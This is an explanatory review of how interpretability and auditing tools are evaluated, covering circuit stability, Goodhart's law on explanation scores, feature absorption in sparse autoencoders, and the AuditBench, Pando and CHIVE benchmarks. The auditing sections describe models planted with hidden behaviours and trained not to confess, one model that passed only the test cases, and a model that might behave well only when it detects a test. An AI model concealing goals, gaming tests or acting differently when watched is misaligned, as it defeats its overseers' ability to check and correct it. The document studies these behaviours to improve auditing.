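Some researchers do not think an explanation has to be unique. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the model. But explanations that agree on the current tests could disagree on new inputs, and the score gives no basis for choosing between them.

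### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis reported brain activity related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. The paper argues that interpretability needs safeguards like this correction, and that researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data.

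Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much such estimates vary by resampling the example sentences 100 times and searching for a circuit each time. They compared circuits by overlap, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.56, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

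Changing the settings could have a larger effect. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct must name a year later than the one given, one search found a circuit with 28 connections and another found one with 10. Their error rates were 19% and 20%, so faithfulness alone could hardly separate them, yet they shared only three connections (an overlap of 0.086). Some of this instability may come from small samples or approximations, so it does not prove that the explanation is non-identifiable. The overlap also treats all connections equally, and the three they share could be a small but important core.

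*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four problems, which call for different remedies.

| Problem | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The circuit changes with the sample of sentences | More data, and reporting the variation |
| Poor fit | No circuit of the permitted kind matches the model | Another kind of explanation |
| Non-identifiability | P and Q each suffice | More targeted interventions, or stricter limits on what counts as an explanation |
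| Mismatch with the claim | A classifier detects information that the network does not use | Comparison with a randomised network |

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests that statisticians could define the share of variance a circuit explains, like the R² of a regression, and correct for testing thousands of neurons. If someone tests 10,000 irrelevant neurons at the usual 5% level, about 500 will look important by chance. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for shared guidelines and continuous review as well. It cites two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about one mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods whose results could not be compared.

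Under the statistical approach, researchers would declare which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. A score could then show whether a circuit does better than one from a randomised network, and whether it beats a rival by more than the uncertainty in the scores. It could identify a single mechanism only if the questions ruled out every other permitted explanation. If the researchers' questions left out Kovařík's rare inputs, even a precise and stable score would not reveal the same danger.

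## Whether scores stay valid once researchers optimise them

A score that is sometimes high for the wrong circuit does limited harm while researchers use it only to describe their results. The harm grows when raising the score becomes their goal, because they then look for anything that raises it. The same would happen with any number that a whole field optimises.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar form, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

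Pixel-removal scores can become less valid once researchers optimise them. Random importance values beat Grad-CAM on one of these scores, probably because they scattered the masked pixels. If nobody is trying to raise the score, few methods may scatter pixels, and a high score may be reasonable evidence of faithfulness. Once researchers select methods by their scores, the ones that scatter pixels will tend to win, so a high score becomes weaker evidence of faithfulness even though the formula hasn't changed.

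### Searching for the best score

Researchers usually invent an explanation method and then score it. Zhou and Shah (2022) point out in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that researchers could instead search directly for the explanation with the highest score.

They optimised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. For their versions of these scores, they ranked all the words in a text, removed or restored them one at a time in that order, and averaged the results. The average sentence in their data had 19 words, which can be ranked in about 120 quadrillion ways, so they used a shortcut called beam search. It tries each word as the most important and keeps the best few options. It then tries each remaining word in second place, again keeps the best few, and continues until every word has a rank.

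The earlier model outputs 0.7 if A or B is present, plus 0.3 if C is present. On their own, A and B each score 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, while C scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A search that keeps only one option therefore picks A or B. If it picks A, adding B next gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while adding C instead gives 0.3 − 0 = 0.3, so the final ranking is A, B, C.

Zhou and Shah tested the search on a model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The search kept the best 100 options at each step.

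| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Even a search that kept only one option scored 0.697, and it took less than a tenth of the time LIME did.

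Zhou and Shah then looked for signs of Goodhart's law. Of four scores other than its target, the search did best on one and was competitive on two. Random explanations ranked first on the fourth, which they attribute to a flaw in that score. When they added noise to the rankings, the search's advantage on its target score shrank but did not disappear.

They also planted words that a model had to rely on. They gave each review a random label, so that the original text was useless for predicting it, and added or replaced words according to the label. They measured how many of the planted words each method ranked at the top. When they added a single word, the search and LIME both found it every time. When they added a sentence to the positive reviews only, the search did best, finding 92% of the planted words to LIME's 84%. But when they added a sentence to both kinds of review, the search found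 67%, LIME found 72%, and the plain gradient, which had the lowest score of any real method in the table, found 70%.

Zhou and Shah conclude that the results largely dispel the worry about Goodhart's law, since the search produced reasonable explanations even though it optimised the score. But while the search clearly beat other methods on the target score, it was not consistently better at finding what the model relied on.

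### Is the score a definition or an indicator?

Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who accepts a score as the measure of quality should use an explanation method that does not maximise that score.

If a score defines faithfulness, the explanation with the highest score is the most faithful one. LIME is then only a slower and less accurate way of looking for that explanation, so there is no reason to use it. Anyone who accepts this definition also has to accept its other implications. For example, one existing score checks only whether removing the top-ranked word changes the model's decision. Zhou and Shah prove that no method can beat occlusion on this score, because occlusion ranks words by the effect of removing each one. But the adjectives in "This movie is great, superb and beautiful" can stand in for one another, like A and B in the earlier model. Removing any one of them may not change the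 decision, so the score could treat all three as unimportant.

A definition also needs support from outside the score. Zhou and Shah note that researchers can turn any explanation method into a score by measuring how close other explanations are to its own. LIME would score perfectly on closeness to LIME, but that isn't a reason to prefer it to other methods.

The other answer is that the score only indicates faithfulness. A method with a lower score could then be more faithful, and a high score is weaker evidence of faithfulness if someone searched for it, because the search would exploit any flaw that raised the score. The gradient's success with the planted sentences supports this answer. Researchers who treat the score this way need separate evidence that it still indicates faithfulness when explanations are optimised for it. Zhou and Shah recommend their search to practitioners, but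 they also want researchers to test whether explanations have a measurable practical benefit.

### Raising the score without changing the explanation

Zhou and Shah kept the model fixed and changed the explanation. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) changed the model and kept the explanations fixed. They built a wrapper around a text classifier that detects whether the input is a normal text, only the highlighted words, or a text with those words removed. The wrapper passes normal texts to the original classifier, so the predictions and explanations for them stay the same. For the other two kinds of input, it outputs whatever gives the best score.

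Suppose the classifier's confidence that a review is positive falls from 70% to 40% when someone removes the highlighted words. The comprehensiveness score is the size of that drop, 0.3. If the wrapper detects that words are missing and returns a confidence of 0 instead, the score rises to 0.7.

| Source of the highlights | Comprehensiveness on film reviews | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
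| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, random highlights scored higher than any of the real methods did without it.

This trick requires control of the model, so it is not a risk when a researcher compares explanations of a fixed model supplied by someone else. It matters more when benchmark entrants submit both a model and its explanations, or when a company reports scores for its own product. A developer could produce similar behaviour without intending to cheat, by training a model to raise the score.

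Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a score designed to catch a different trick, in which an explanation encodes the model's answer, for instance by highlighting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". EVAL-X uses a separate model to predict the correct label from the highlighted words alone. That model can't work out the label from a lone full stop, so its accuracy should drop. The researchers instead highlighted the words in each review that were most typical of the predicted label in the training data. With ten words highlighted, the separate model was 83.7% accurate, compared with 92.5% for the original classifier. The drop was smaller than the researchers' ten-point threshold for detection, although the highlights used nothing from the classifier except its answer.

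### A leaderboard for question answering

These experiments show that people can inflate scores, but not how much this happens in ordinary research. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022), Schuff, Adel and colleagues looked for evidence in HotpotQA, a public contest in which systems answer questions using Wikipedia and select the sentences that support each answer. For example, one question asks for the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi, so a good explanation needs one sentence saying that Ghanzi is in the Kalahari and another giving the Kalahari's area. The leaderboard ranks systems by how closely their answers and sentences match those chosen by human annotators.

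The researchers took ten systems from the leaderboard and added five artificial ones, including one that paired correct answers with random sentences. Seventy-five people rated the results, five for each system. They judged, among other things, whether an explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct. Most of the rank correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5. When the researchers used a statistical analysis to group related measures, the ratings of explanations fell into a different group from the score used to rank the leaderboard.

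The researchers also calculated the correlations for systems submitted within a moving 12-month window. The correlation between the leaderboard score and the ratings fell over time from moderately positive to weak, and in some cases negative. Goodhart's law predicts this, but the evidence is limited. There were only ten real systems, so each window contained just a few. Later systems may also have been more alike, which would lower the correlation even if nobody had exploited the score. The ratings also measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

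### Feature absorption

In sparse autoencoders, a training program does the optimising, and the damage is easier to trace. Researchers train autoencoders to use few features at a time because they expect sparse features to be easier to interpret. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that training for sparsity can make features misleading.

Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". But the autoencoder can activate one fewer feature on that word by building "starts with S" into the "short" feature and leaving the general one inactive. The general feature then means "starts with S, except for 'short'". Researchers call this feature absorption.

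If the two features are perpendicular and have activations of 3 and 4 on "short", the usual L1 penalty is 3 + 4 = 7. A single feature pointing in their combined direction gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, which reduces the penalty to 5. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that both this penalty and a fixed limit on the number of active features favour absorption when reconstruction is equally good.

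Chanin and colleagues first demonstrated absorption with four artificial features. An autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one occurred only with another, absorption appeared in that pair and the other two were unaffected. In an autoencoder for Gemma 2, they found a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S" but was inactive on "short". A feature for "short" was active instead, and removing it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in autoencoders that were sparser or had more features.

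A description can easily score well even when the feature is inactive on some of the cases it describes. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature that might be active on 95% of words starting with S and miss the other 5% for no apparent reason. If it were never active on other words, the description "starts with S" would have an IoU of 0.95. The gaps could matter much more if the feature were supposed to detect deception but missed a specific kind because that kind had its own feature.

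Jin and colleagues tried to reduce absorption by adding a penalty, C2R, that discourages similar features from sharing a concept. They trained each of four designs five times on Gemma 2.

| Design | Absorption rate | Description score | Model's output preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.931 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Batch TopK with C2R | 0.066 | 0.931 | 0.963 |
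| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.931 | 0.960 |

The absorption rate varied fivefold, while the description scores were almost identical. Optimising for absorption alone would not be safe either. When the researchers applied their penalty less selectively, absorption fell sharply, but reconstruction got much worse and the features overlapped more.

More sparsity can make the learned features worse even without this kind of overlap in meaning. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports an experiment with artificial data in which 11 features were active at a time on average. An autoencoder that also used 11 at a time learned the true features exactly. When an autoencoder used only 5, it mixed related features together, and this affected every feature it learned.

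Better reconstruction can mislead in a similar way. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. A design called Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations better by exploiting accidental overlaps between features, without learning the features themselves. As in SAEBench, Matryoshka autoencoders had the best features despite poor reconstruction.

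### Why perplexity is different

Language modelling appears to be an exception to Goodhart's law. Researchers have tried to lower perplexity for many years with little gaming of the metric, and their models have become far more capable. Marks's proposal for an auditing win rate relies on this precedent.

One condition for a score to stay valid under optimisation is that the test uses an answer the model cannot see. Perplexity meets this condition because a language model has to predict each word before seeing it. If the test text leaks into the training data, however, the model can do well by memorising it. Zhou and Shah point out that most explanation scores have no hidden answer. They use only the input, the explanation and the model's outputs, all of which are available to the explanation method, so it can maximise the score directly.

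Perplexity also rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose the next word is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has a perplexity of about 1.84, the lowest possible in this case. An overconfident model that assigns 90% and 10% has a perplexity of about 2.15.

The most important condition is that improving the score requires the ability people want. Hsia and colleagues argue that a benchmark is useful only if concerted efforts to optimise it necessarily bring the desired progress. Their example is ImageNet, where lowering the error rate required advances in computer vision. Similarly, knowing some chemistry makes it easier to predict the next word in a chemistry textbook. Perplexity, which measures next-word prediction, is less informative about abilities that prediction does not require, such as honesty, so developers need other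 tests for those.

Parts of interpretability meet some of these conditions. Researchers can test a neuron's description on texts the description's author has not seen, and can check ARC's estimates against a network's real outputs. But absorption shows that testing against hidden answers is not enough. An autoencoder with absorption can have a lower training loss even on new activations, because the loss rewards sparse reconstruction rather than the readable features people want.

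A score also has to be precise enough to reveal small improvements. When Chanin compared similar autoencoders, only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish differences between the designs from random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Researchers who optimised spurious correlation removal, a measure Chanin advises against using, could make their autoencoders represent features less accurately. In a test with known features, an autoencoder that represented them perfectly scored lower on this measure than 11 of 35 trained ones.

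Planted behaviours come closer to meeting the conditions, because an auditor has to find something that only the test's designers know. But Zhou and Shah note that such tests cover only the behaviours researchers can plant. Tools could also score higher just by detecting traces of the planting process. For the score to stay meaningful, the designers would have to keep adding new kinds of behaviour, vary how they plant them, and keep them secret until the tools had been tested.

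## Whether high-scoring tools help people and agents predict or audit models

A tool that passes a secret test must also help whoever uses it. Researchers mainly measure this by checking whether someone with the tool can predict what a model will do or find a hidden behaviour in it.

### Simulatability

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output on new inputs. By this standard, an explanation is good if it improves those predictions. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this in two ways. In forward simulation, people study some explained examples and then predict the model's output for different inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the model's output for an edited version of the input.

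A poorly designed test can make explanations look useful when they aren't. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees it can read off the model's prediction. Hase and Bansal therefore never showed an explanation of the input being tested. They also chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, so someone who always gave the correct label would match the model's prediction only half the time.

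Thirty-two undergraduates made 2,166 predictions, first without explanations and then with them. On tables of personal data, LIME raised their accuracy by about 11 percentage points from 71%. On film reviews, none of the five methods clearly helped. The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but these ratings did not predict whether they would get the answer right. The study was small, so it could easily have missed modest effects.

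One failure shows that an explanation must apply to a new input to help predict the model's answer. The model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and a method called Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. An edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", along with other changes, and the model judged it negative. Anchor's explanation didn't help predict this because it applied only when "bittersweet" was present.

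In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran larger experiments with 1,150 people online. Participants studied 15 pictures in three rounds of five. After each round, they predicted a network's answers for seven new pictures, shown without heat maps. The utility score is the accuracy of people who studied heat maps divided by the accuracy of people who studied the same pictures without them, combined over the rounds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

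| Heat map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves of two plant families | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The plain gradient was among the worst methods for noticing that a network relied on snow to recognise wolves, but among the best for leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

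Colin and colleagues compared these results with a faithfulness score based on removing pixels. On the two tasks where heat maps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best faithfulness scores. With only six methods and two tasks, this is weak evidence that faithfulness and usefulness conflict, but it doesn't support using one as a proxy for the other. The researchers' explanation is that a heat map shows which part of an image a network uses, but not what it detects there. Someone who learns that the network uses a fox's ears still doesn't know which ear shape it associates with which species.

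### Language models as simulators

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have a language model make the predictions. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found signs that these simulators mostly do the original task themselves. A simulator given only the class names, with no examples or explanations, matched a text classifier's answers more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The classifier had misclassified half the texts, so the simulator must have shared many of its mistakes.

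The content of the explanations made little difference to the scores. Two methods both scored 0.712 for a classifier that sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, although one explained "dentist" with words about teeth and dentistry and the other with academic words, such as "Professor", that counted against the class.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. An explanation that revealed only that Class 1 meant "surgeon" contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet it beat every real concept-based method. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and testing more of the inputs the classifier gets wrong.

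Unfamiliar tasks also make it harder to succeed without the explanation. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) explained AI players of a survival game, each trained to have its own preferences, such as avoiding fights with monsters. A language model derived predictions from each explanation, and the researchers ran the player to check them. Explanations that a language model wrote without a structured process scored 0.99 for fluency, but only 14% of the predictions derived from them were right. Testing each claim on the player before including it raised this to 46%.

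### Tools that describe activations in words

Predicting a classifier's answers is easier than auditing a model that may hide something. Auditors can use black-box tools, which work only with a model's inputs and outputs, or white-box tools, which use its internals. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders are recent white-box tools that produce ordinary sentences.

A question to an activation oracle, such as "What is the model's goal?", contains placeholder tokens. Near the start of the oracle's own computation, the researchers add an activation from the model under study at each placeholder:

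h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's activation, v is the activation under study, and ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so that activations from different layers have a similar influence.

*Activation Oracles* describes training oracles on about a million examples with known answers. They learned to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. The researchers then tested the oracles on models with planted secrets, which were not used in training. Twenty of these models hinted at a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. It also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of three kinds of secret.

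A natural language autoencoder doesn't need known answers. Both of its halves are adapted copies of the model under study, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), and training rewards them for accurately rebuilding the activation from the description.

This reward does not guarantee that the description is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that it doesn't penalise false additions that leave the rebuilt activation unchanged. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves more generally that no reconstruction score can certify truth, because reconstruction does not depend on what the words mean. If both halves used "dog" for cats and "cat" for dogs, they could rebuild every activation perfectly, yet every description of a dog or cat would be wrong.

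In one test from the same paper, a hint in the prompt sometimes caused a model's answer. A simple classifier could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused it, but monitors who read the descriptions recovered little of this information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tracked performance on auditing tasks during training. Performance improved on every task at first, but longer training could make it worse on some. The training score therefore can't replace measuring uplift directly.

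### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift much as Marks, one of the team, had proposed. The team made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only when the topic is relevant.

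Each behaviour has four versions, because the researchers planted it with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with the model and guesses the hidden behaviour up to ten times, succeeding if any guess is right. The researchers compared 13 configurations, one with chat alone and 12 with an added tool, and ran each 16 times per model.

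| Configuration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat plus scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat plus scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat plus scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat plus summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In their March 2026 announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues report about 37% for chat alone. The top three tools are all black-box. Text completion makes the model continue a plain document, user sampling makes it write the user's side of a conversation, and prefilling writes the start of its reply for it. "Scaffolded" means another language model supplies many varied prompts. Without scaffolding, the three tools did no better than chat alone.

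White-box tools helped with some models. On models that had learned a planted behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9% with the five white-box tools and 40.2% with chat alone. With the stronger training against confession, these tools made the agent slightly worse on average. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. The overall ranking therefore depends on which training methods the benchmark includes, and nobody knows which method produces models most like a future model that hides something.

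Tools can also perform very differently across behaviours, which an average doesn't show. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts and activation oracles in 14, though the announcement reports the rates as 0% and 88%. If the oracles had made no difference on the other 55 models, this gain would have raised their overall success rate by only about 1.5 points, but an auditor worried about hidden political views would still want to know about it. Two of the scaffolded tools succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts, so the gain was not unique to white-box tools.

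### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without the agent, by having a language model judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

- **The agent neglects the tool.** In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.
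- **The output distracts the agent.** With summaries from Petri, the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, partly because it spent less time questioning the model itself.
- **The agent misses the point of the evidence.** One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about coding and puzzles.

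The gap is a problem for any score that grades an explanation by its content alone. A correct description among hundreds of irrelevant ones can get a perfect score and still be useless to an agent that doesn't notice it. But uplift depends on the agent as well as the tool, so a poor result may be due to a weak agent. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve.

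### Pando

AuditBench let the scaffolded tools try many new prompts, while most of its white-box tools analysed a fixed set of 50. The best tools may have done better partly because they collected more evidence. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues controlled for this in their benchmark *Pando* (April 2026) by giving every method the same examples.

The experiment used 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, trained to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, called fields. Each copy learned a rule that used one to four of the fields. For example, one rule answers "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the copies also learned to state their real reasons, a third learned to give false reasons based on other fields, and a third did not learn to give reasons.

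This design addresses a problem that Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. If a model will state its rule when asked, a white-box tool may seem to reveal something that a simple question would have revealed too. They prove a limit on what a tool can add:

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Acc is the best possible accuracy with the given information. D is the set of examples, V is the model's stated reason, W is the tool's output, X is a new input and Y is the model's answer to it. I measures how much information W adds about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If W adds nothing, I and the gain in accuracy are both 0. If I is 0.02 nats, the tool can raise accuracy by at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The lower limit of zero applies only to an ideal predictor, which can ignore useless information, and AuditBench's agent could not always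 do this.

In the experiment, a language model received ten inputs, the trained model's answers to them, and one tool's output for them. It proposed a rule, which a second language model applied to 90 new inputs. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Extra information | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
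| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's stated reasons were true, asking for them worked best. Otherwise, the best methods were the gradient and relevance patching, a related attribution method. The other white-box tools did not reliably help, including the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into predictions of the next token.

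To find out why, Zhong and colleagues analysed the importance each tool gave to five of the fields in models that decided whether to buy a car. They measured how much of the variation in these values could be explained by which field it was, and how much more by whether the model's rule used that field.

| Tool | Explained by which field it is | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 55.5% |
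| Gradient | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder, raw activations | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |

A tool that always gives "brand" a high value and "colour" a low one, whether or not the model's rule uses either, provides no information about the model's decision. The logit lens behaved somewhat like this. It detected that the model was processing a car's brand, but not whether the brand affected the answer. TCAV also distinguishes between encoding a concept and using it, and does so with gradients.

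Gradients produced modest gains. A simple program that looked for decision trees consistent with the ten examples, without access to the model's internals, scored 77.1% with no reasons and 78.5% with false ones. It had the advantage of being designed to search for the right kind of rule. Its success suggests that the gradient methods helped partly by compensating for the language model's imperfect use of the examples. Gradients had a clearer advantage in identifying the right fields, but the language model also had to work out thresholds, such as a risk above 70.

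### CHIVE

Both benchmarks rely on planted behaviours. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviours that nobody planted. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and flags surprising responses. An investigating agent then edits the prompt in different ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

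In one case, the language model Gemma 3 27B explained a piece of code in which randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The function's misleading input names, "max" and "min", caused most of these errors. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such results into a test. A predictor reads the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. It may make up to five calls to one tool that reads the model's activations, but it may not run the edit. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that substantially changed the behaviour's frequency than to a randomly chosen edit that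 didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the results for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini much worse at predicting. Results were similar with a second model, more tool calls and an automated search for better prompts.

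The predictors made some use of the tools. In the randomNum case, the natural language autoencoder described a number "between min and max", which helped the predictor. In another case, the user had named no streaming channel, and Gemma chose "xqc", a default value it had copied from the description of an unrelated function. The autoencoder's texts mentioned famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default value would have no effect.

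The tools' outputs usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's texts stated the link for only three (0.6%). Weaker clues were common but added almost nothing to what a predictor could already see in the conversation. The autoencoder also made Claude more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

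Some researchers defend such tools as a source of hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models. Both models named the cause within three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Four cases are too few to reject the defence, but they suggest that researchers should compare a tool's hypotheses with those a language model can produce without the tool.

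### Marks's defence of interpretability tools

Marks, who supervised the work, said that it was a fair test, that he had thought the tools might help, and that the result lowered his opinion of them. But in comments on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post that presents CHIVE, he argued that the test favours behavioural methods. CHIVE finds the right answers by editing prompts, so it includes only behaviours caused by visible, editable parts of a prompt. A careful reader of the conversation has a good chance of spotting those parts.

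He expects white-box tools to be most useful where behavioural tests are hard to run. A model might refrain from harming someone only because it detects a possible test, without saying so in its output. Testing this would require a very realistic scenario with an opportunity for serious harm, which is difficult to build. A model might also give answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice, while its activations contain information about them.

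This is a good reason not to judge every use of these tools by CHIVE. But in the situations Marks describes, researchers are also least able to check whether a tool is right. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat CHIVE as a proxy and consider failure on it a bad sign for harder cases. Anthropic uses similar tools in its published safety assessments of new models. The post advises treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive until they do better on a test like CHIVE.

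### Why the rankings differ

The three benchmarks ask different questions and allow different kinds of evidence.

| | AuditBench | Pando | CHIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | 14 planted behaviours | Planted decision rules | Natural behaviours |
| Task | Name the hidden behaviour | Predict answers to new inputs | Predict whether an edit changes a behaviour |
| Evidence without a tool | Any conversation the agent starts | Ten fixed examples | One conversation |
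| New experiments on the model | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Tools that helped | Mainly scaffolded black-box tools | Gradient methods | None |

The tools that did best on AuditBench collect new responses, which the other two benchmarks forbid. Gradient methods did best on Pando but were not tested on AuditBench or CHIVE. They would be an obvious tool to try on CHIVE, because gradients estimate the effect of a change to the input, which is close to what CHIVE tests. Activation oracles were tested on AuditBench and CHIVE but not on Pando. Only sparse autoencoders were tested on all three, and they gave little or no benefit except on a few behaviours in AuditBench.

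Uplift also depends on who receives the explanation, and it can be negative. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to other language models. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Activation oracles and similar tools had earlier helped uncover planted behaviours, but they failed on CHIVE's natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to find because narrow training leaves unusual traces. A model that hides the word "tree" may have activations related to trees even when the conversation isn't about trees, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. With a natural behaviour, the cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, such as the name "max", and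 nothing in the activations seems out of place.

Results also vary among planted behaviours. AuditBench's success rates, averaged over tools, ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the models were trained. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also reports that the interpretability of such models depends strongly on the training method. Success on one type of planted behaviour is therefore weak evidence of success on another, and even weaker evidence of success on natural behaviours.

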